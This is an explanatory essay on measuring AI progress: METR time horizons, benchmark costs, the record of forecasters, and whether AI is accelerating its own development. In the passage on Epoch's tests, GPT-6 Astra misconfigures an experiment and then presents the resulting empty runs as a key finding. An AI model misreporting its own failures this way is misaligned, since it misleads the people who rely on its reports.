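GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong. Those two points imply a β of about 0.56, and on the same curve GPT-5 has a 20% chance of completing a task of about twelve and a half hours. A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore fail at shorter tasks and succeed at longer ones. The hours measure how long a task takes a human expert, not how long the model works.

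Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling covers the same distance. The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about an hour for the best models in March 2025. That is almost 11 doublings in six years, or roughly one every seven months, which is the rate METR reported at the time.

The trend has become steeper since. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The difference between the two rates is larger than it may look:

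- Doubling every 7 months: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3-fold a year
- Doubling every 3.6 months: 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10-fold a year

Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 11 and the faster one by 100. A shorter doubling time also means that growth has accelerated in the strict sense. The doubling time seems to have shortened in stages. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put it at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

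Some of this acceleration may be temporary. Developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. When reinforcement learning used only a small part of their computing power, they could increase it many times over in a year. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as their total computing power, and the doubling time might lengthen again.

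### Why the hours are less certain than the trend

Comparing the figure of one hour in March 2025 with that of 27 hours in November 2026 is not a reliable check on METR's new rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The comparison gives 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, but that slower rate reflects both the improvement in the models and the change in the test.

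METR had to change the test because models became too capable for it. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Once a model succeeds at nearly all of them, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of the hardest tasks. New tasks may also suit models better or worse than old ones of the same length. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it found the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

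Long tasks also take a lot of work to time. Having two specialists each do 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. In the January version, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the uncertainty range was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the original tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Including people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the normal difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere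 from about 12 to 62 hours.

The trend still holds because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, who finish faster than a typical expert. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. If it happened, the estimated horizons of recent models are probably too low, and progress has been faster than the graph shows.

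Like test scores, time horizons are hard to compare because equal steps on the scale may not be equal improvements. Nobody knows whether doubling from one-hour to two-hour tasks is as big an improvement as doubling from 10 hours to 20. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) finds this problem in every measure of AI.

The shape of the curve therefore depends partly on the choice of units. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one index. On that index, the best models have improved in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models that do not reason before answering have improved by 6 points a year. METR's graph shows exponential growth over the same period, and both can accurately describe the same models. Progress on both measures has been faster since reasoning models arrived. Neither measure shows whether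 AI in late 2026 is ten times "better" than a year earlier, and that question probably has no answer.

Individual benchmarks are even harder to use to measure the speed of progress, because models soon reach the top of the scale. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) found that tests meant to challenge models for years now do so for only months. On Humanity's Last Exam, which its makers designed to be hard for AI and to favour human experts, frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year.

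### Cheaper answers and solved problems

Costs are easier to compare over time, since a dollar is the same unit on every test. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI o3 model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a more than 700-fold drop.

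How fast prices fall depends on the subject and on how new the achievement is. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles. They fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, perhaps because the first company to get there can briefly charge a premium. Two years later the rate is about 4.7-fold. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), compares these figures with historical prices for electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing, none of which ever fell as quickly.

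In this comparison, "fast" means faster than earlier technologies by the same kind of measure. But AI companies that lose money may be charging less than their services cost to run. The figures also concern abilities that AI already had, and the newest and largest models have become more expensive to use, partly because they reason for longer. The fall in price matters most for who can use AI, since a student or a criminal may be able to afford an ability that only a rich laboratory could afford a year earlier.

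Progress in mathematics can be judged without a scale, because a famous problem is either open or solved. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, but it withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. In November, AI was used to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult problems. At the start of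 2025, the best score on the benchmark's easier main set was no more than about 24%.

### Why the same models fail at office work

Epoch AI also tests models on the ordinary work of its own staff, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Its researchers grade the results by hand against the requirements they would expect an employee to meet. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met this standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

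In an October round of the same project, for example, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other AI models. Astra gave those models too little room to write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. They also gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style and asked it for a graphic, but it produced a chart cluttered with far too much information.

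One reason a system can help solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades and then misread its own experiment is that failed attempts do little harm in mathematics. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. It made progress on roughly 9% of them, which produced hundreds of results because people or programs can check proofs and discard the bad ones. An employee whose work was usable 9% of the time would lose the job, because someone would have to go through all of it to find the usable part.

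The two kinds of test also define success differently. A time horizon normally refers to success half the time, whereas Epoch counts a task as done only if the work meets every requirement. If a model has an 82% chance of meeting each of a report's ten requirements, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore warn that a score of 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, and the requirements still unmet may be the hardest.

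Developers have also trained models most heavily on tasks where a computer can check the answer. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment, and models did much worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new tasks and said the result did not surprise him. Progress is uneven even between mathematics and programming. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in programming.

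The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks data from AI companies discredit the famous graphs of AI progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared the graphs with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

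Naam makes a good case against people who think a 27-hour horizon means a model can replace an employee for three days. His case against METR is weaker, because he compares the companies' figures with extrapolations rather than with horizons METR measured, and the companies may define tasks and success differently. Models can also do worse on real work than their horizons suggest and still be improving rapidly. Epoch has already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If models reach the required standard on one task after another, they may seem to fail for a long time and then take over many tasks within a short period.

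### How predictions for 2025 turned out

Whether AI has advanced faster than expected depends on whose expectations we use. At the turn of 2025 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked people to forecast the year's progress, and Epoch AI later scored the answers with the organisers. The 421 forecasters were mostly junior people in or near the AI industry, and few groups were likelier to predict rapid progress. Half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that the outcome would be extremely bad.

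| Question | Latest value when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
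| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. It was too high on SWE-bench, where forecasters expected rapid gains because companies were training hard for the benchmark and scores usually climb quickly in the middle of the range. The Cybench forecast was too low, partly because forecasters thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores, which might attract regulators.

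The forecasters did worse on developments outside the laboratory. Revenue was nearly double their forecast. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them a starting figure that was months old. But even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic forecasters assumed would have led to only $19 billion. Their forecast of public concern was three times too high.

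People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast these results about as well as people who expected them later, so a good record over one year is little help in deciding whose long-range forecast to trust. The forecasters were, as a group, enthusiastic about AI. If they were roughly right about benchmarks, anyone who expected much less of AI in 2025 was wrong.

### The expert panel's short-range forecasts

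The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters is more cautious, and progress has surprised it more. In November and December 2025, the institute asked the panel about the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems, matching the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030.

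The result is less dramatic than it sounds. As a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a model with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to nearly 60% could plausibly have got the same score. The best earlier models had solved one problem each and three between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two. Still, the forecast for 2026 was clearly too low. In a September 2025 paper, the institute had found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. The panel behind the 2026 forecast was not unanimous, and a quarter of its superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

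In the spring of 2026 the institute asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

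The panel's longer forecast also looks slow already. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The May figure is 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. The horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027 if it doubled every seven months, and in October 2026 if it doubled every 3.6 months. These dates are extrapolations, and the 80% horizon may not grow at the same rate as the 50% horizon, but progress would have to slow sharply for the experts' date to be right.

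People closest to the measurement made better forecasts. In an informal poll of about a dozen METR staff, the average answer was a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is between the two. The recent trend was visible, then, but many experts seem to have given it too little weight, perhaps because they expected it to level off, as most trends eventually do.

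### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The forecasters whose dates receive the most attention have been wrong in both directions. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Many readers took the title as a prediction. In a note added in November 2025, the group explained that 2027 was the single most likely year when the scenario was published, but that its median dates were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because a forecast of this kind has a long tail of late dates.

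After publication, the group moved its forecasts later. In the scenario, an "automated coder" arrives in early 2027. This is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. At the beginning of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032.

Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the dates earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, to mid 2028 and mid 2030, mainly because METR's horizons were growing faster than they had assumed and the coding ability of Claude Opus 4.6 impressed them. They also judged that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed. The scenario reaches an automated coder about two years after its publication. At 65% of that speed, it would take a little over three years, until spring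 2028.

The forecast dates hardly changed in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted "huge weaknesses" in their main method, extrapolating the trend in time horizons to the level of an automated coder. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now think a "superhuman AI researcher" is likely to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather have as its only researchers than a team of the world's best humans working without AI. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had previously given such AI an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65%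 chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which they calculated that AI had already sped up progress at the company 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They conclude that the model was wrong and the dates should be earlier. A sceptic could reply that the measurement may be wrong instead, since the result was so improbable. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, and outsiders can't check the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted most of it.

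Good forecasters revise their dates when new evidence comes in, and if they can predict the direction of a revision, they should already have made it. But within a year, the best-known specialists moved their forecasts for comparable milestones from late 2029 to 2028 and then to 2027, so the month and year in their headline deserve little trust. The direction of the latest revisions is more informative, because new measurements have mostly exceeded what the specialists expected.

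### Predictions that came too early

Many forecasts in the history of AI have also overestimated the pace of progress. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, 39 years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

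Geoffrey Hinton, who later became alarmed because he had underestimated AI, overestimated it in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. That period ended in 2021, and hospitals still need radiologists. As of October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) was still collecting news relevant to this prediction, including Microsoft's announcement that its AI tool outperforms doctors on difficult diagnostic cases. Hinton was thinking about how well a program could read an image, but when radiologists become unnecessary also depends on the rest of their work, on regulators and on hospitals.

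Some recent predictions of very fast progress failed within months. In a LessWrong thread started by tdo, one commenter noted that *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. Another pointed to the scenario's steepest curve for time horizons, which reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. The actual record the following April was 1.5 hours. ryan_greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments for a time horizon of eight hours at 50% success by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached just over two hours.

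These misses should make people cautious about predicted dates for dramatic events, including the predictions now circulating for 2027. But the recent forecasts were early by months, not by decades as Simon's was. They also came from people who expected exceptionally fast progress. By November 2026, the horizon was well past the eight hours that had once seemed too bold a forecast.

Since 2025, AI has advanced faster than many experts expected on many benchmarks, but this isn't true for every expert or every measure. The typical panel member underestimated progress on programming tests. Enthusiasts were about right on benchmarks, but they underestimated revenue and expected some of their boldest predictions to come true too soon.

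### Surprise is a loss of warning time

When an AI capability arrives earlier than expected, people have less time to prepare for it. A government that had relied on the median expert's forecast would have expected models to reach 33% on those programming problems in 2030, five years too late. Frequent surprises are a reason to prepare for a wide range of dates, including early ones, rather than make safety measures depend on anyone's best guess.

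To show that an AI advance is dangerous, one has to say what it lets somebody do. The fact that it surprised forecasters is not evidence of danger. A model that proves a theorem earlier than expected doesn't put anyone at risk by doing so, and a slow development that everyone expected can still kill people.

One question in the 2025 survey does connect the two. OpenAI rated how much its models could help with biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating would rise from "medium" to "high" that year, and it did. Many forecasters had argued that models would not invent truly new threats, which seems to have been correct, but OpenAI's definition of "high" also covered giving meaningful help to somebody with only basic training. Here the ability itself is the reason for concern, and those who had relied on the forecast had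 less time than they thought to put safeguards in place.

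## Whether AI will speed up its own development

The 2026 warnings add the claim that AI systems will soon do so much of the research behind their successors that progress becomes far faster than people can manage. This is a stronger claim than that AI will beat forecasts, which it could do without contributing anything to its own progress. *Pacing the Frontier* is largely about the possibility of such a speedup, and Jakub Pachocki expects AI to end up driving most of its own development.

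### Good's argument

The idea goes back to Irving John Good, a British mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In a 1965 paper, he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* quotes Good's conclusion that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

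*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the feedback that speeds up AI development can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres. The argument doesn't need a single program that rewrites its own code, which is what people often picture. It only needs the improvements from one round to make the next round more productive.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because research problems also get harder as machines improve. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as good at research as the one before, but each improvement takes three times as much work as the last. Each generation then takes one and a half times as long to develop as the one before, and progress slows even though machines do all the research. An intelligence explosion requires the researchers' ability to grow faster than the difficulty of the work.

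Disputes about recursive self-improvement are often partly about what the term means. Two METR researchers note that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that keeps accelerating, or for AI that needs no human researchers. It is already happening under the loosest definition, but the warnings depend on a stronger one.

### A simple model of the feedback

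Let software quality mean how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power, so that quality doubles when the same result takes half the computing. Let r be the number of doublings in software quality that one doubling of research effort yields. A simple rule that fits this definition is

time for the next doubling ∝ A / E^r

where A is the present software quality and E is the research effort. Better software makes the next doubling take longer, because researchers have already found the easy improvements, and more effort makes it quicker.

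Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of computers stays the same. When software quality doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research, so E doubles along with A. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next four take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 9.1 months | 6.9 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
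| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 18.2 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

With r at 1.4, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, so even infinitely many doublings would take a total of only 12 / (1 − 0.76), or about 50 months. Software cannot become infinitely good in about four years, so some limit has to stop the process, but the model can't be used to predict how soon. The 76% figure also depends on the form of the rule. If doubling the effort exactly doubles the speed of research at any given moment, and r is still 1.4 in the long run, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last and the total is about five and a half years.

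With r at 0.7, growth slows over time, but there can still be a large jump at the start. Suppose full automation multiplies research effort by ten overnight. Since 10^0.7 is about 5, a doubling that would have taken 12 months takes 2.4. The next three take 2.9, 3.6 and 4.5 months, so software is 16 times as good after little more than a year. Only after eight doublings does the next one take a year again. A regulator trying to keep up might not notice that growth was slowing, so the warnings could be right about the danger even if r is below 1.

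### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a more complete version of this model. Their "return to R&D" is the same quantity as r, but they do not assume that doubling software quality doubles research effort. If we call the percentage rise in effort from a 1% rise in software quality s, their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

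r × s > 1

The simple model sets s at 1, but s may be much lower in a real company, because people still do part of the research and better software may not help much with the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. At that value, they calculate that the loop sustains itself if one extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raises research effort by at least 15%. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

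To estimate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic offered in February 2025, when AI had almost no effect on productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. That makes r × s about 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make r × s lower. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so the current gain may be above the 9% average.

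The conclusion also depends on the value of r. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of building a model are included. This would put r at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to roughly 7%, which the 9% already exceeds. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than threefold a year, r is lower than the calculation assumes. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, and it can't support a confident answer either way.

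### What happens when computing power runs short

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, because they have to train models to do so. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If AI supplies a million researchers but the company gets no more chips, most of those researchers will be waiting for results.

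Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes the effect. If a fraction p of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If thinking and programming are half the work of research and become ten times faster, research as a whole speeds up only 1.8-fold. Even if they took no time at all, research would only be twice as fast.

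Small differences in p lead to large disagreements about how much productivity must rise to double progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take about a 40-fold gain in productivity, ten times the fourfold gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that making labour about five times faster would be enough. In Amdahl's formula, a 40-fold gain doubles progress if p is 51%, and a fivefold gain does so if p is 63%. Nobody outside the companies can measure p precisely enough to distinguish between these two values.

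The formula also assumes that thinking cannot replace experiments. But a good researcher may get the same information from fewer experiments, or predict a result without running one. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave different answers.

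Shortages like this can turn an acceleration into what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. The feedback starts out strong, and then s falls as the work that AI has made easier stops limiting research. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, rewriting a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Other improvements help only in larger training runs, so their benefit depends on buying more chips.

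But better models bring in revenue and investment, which companies use to buy more chips. This second loop could keep progress accelerating when better software alone would not. It is slower, because data centres and power stations take time to build.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

AI progress has already sped up, but that is only weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. This change came ten months before Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, and roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. We need evidence from inside AI companies to tell whether AI is now speeding up AI research.

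Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, has the most detailed figures. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better code. The estimate that AI made staff four times as productive comes from a March poll of 130 research staff, who had to guess how much they would have produced without it. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

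Tests with a fixed goal give clearer results. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

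Anthropic also tested whether Claude can decide what to do next. Its researchers found 129 moments at which a colleague had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's choice with the person's. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's choice better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's better in 64%.

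This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the test used only moments when the person had chosen badly. In a footnote, Anthropic reports a second set of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, and there the models beat the person's choice only about 20% of the time. A model working alone would face both kinds of moment, with nothing to mark which was which. If the two kinds were equally common, Mythos Preview would beat the human choice about 42% of the time. The rise in scores between models is better evidence of progress than the 64% figure.

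OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on the same day as Pachocki's essay, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of work by a person. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the people's. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as three days of research *output* for each human day, but OpenAI counted how long the agents ran, and an agent can run for hours without finding anything.

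The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the count began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown substantially, and OpenAI does not separate its effect from that of the agents. The company expects overall progress to rise by less than these figures.

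Both companies chose which data to publish, and most of the data describe activity. METR's October assessment of Anthropic is more useful, since the AI Futures Project used it to calculate that AI had sped up the company's progress 1.7-fold. But even if that figure is accurate, it does not show that the loop sustains itself. A tool that made research permanently 1.7 times faster would give only a single jump in speed. The loop sustains itself only if each better model speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress.

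### Whether AI can choose good experiments

If computing power is what limits AI research, the most valuable researchers are those who waste the least of it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming, using eight new research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI being tested described experiments in words, and a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran the experiments on a single chip. Each attempt had 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models six times on each problem and recruited 24 human experts who worked under the same conditions. They compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

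The main result is the computing time an expert needed to reach a score, divided by the computing time a model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model gets a 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the ratio for the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

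The quality of the final results shows no such acceleration, having doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. Both trends can be true because scores usually rise quickly at the start of an attempt and then level off. On the flat part of the curve, a slightly better model can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier. The saved computing time matters for the feedback loop if a company can use it for something else, but it matters less if researchers soon run out of improvements to find.

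Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new idea in the 540 model submissions they classified. The models tuned, combined or modified known methods. Human experts produced no new ideas either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned known methods, 72% combined them and 8% modified them. Problems that last 40 chip-hours may not require new ideas, so the lack of them may not be a serious weakness in the models.

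The models had weaknesses that the best experts lacked. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much a result varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, so that models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress, the ratio for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, but it would be expected if models depend on clear feedback.

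Jaffe and Sherburn also put their three-month trend into two existing models of AI progress. In the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that better choice of experiments alone leads to runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, AI's acceleration of its own development became self-sustaining for most plausible parameter values if AI ran the entire laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to people, this held for only about half of those values, and for none once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. These calculations assume that AI's skill at research in a frontier company improves as fast as its skill on tasks that run on one chip and have quick, clean scores, which nobody has shown.

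TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. This is hard to test because experts disagree about it. Anthropic estimates that, on a set of 92 pairs of safety research proposals, human researchers would agree with its answers about which proposal is better only 77% of the time.

### Two research papers that failed

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on research that has no score to optimize, using a method they call a shadow evaluation. They took the main questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is receiving data unlike its training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had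 six days, $3,000 of access to the model and extra computing power to write its own paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had managed all the engineering, which surprised the project's collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about this had expected errors the agents couldn't fix. The agents' opening ideas were also reasonable and resembled the human authors' early approaches, but the agents' judgment failed after that.

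Both agents started with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up on them within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, often for the same faults the human experts later found, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One of the human authors, Viet Nguyen, said that his agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no such signal existed, which he called "a huge leap".

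The study is very small, with only two questions and five runs. Two of those were practice runs, and one was a repeat with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same way. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, were on the team, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To limit this bias, they published the reviews and the survey responses. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Developers have since released several better models.

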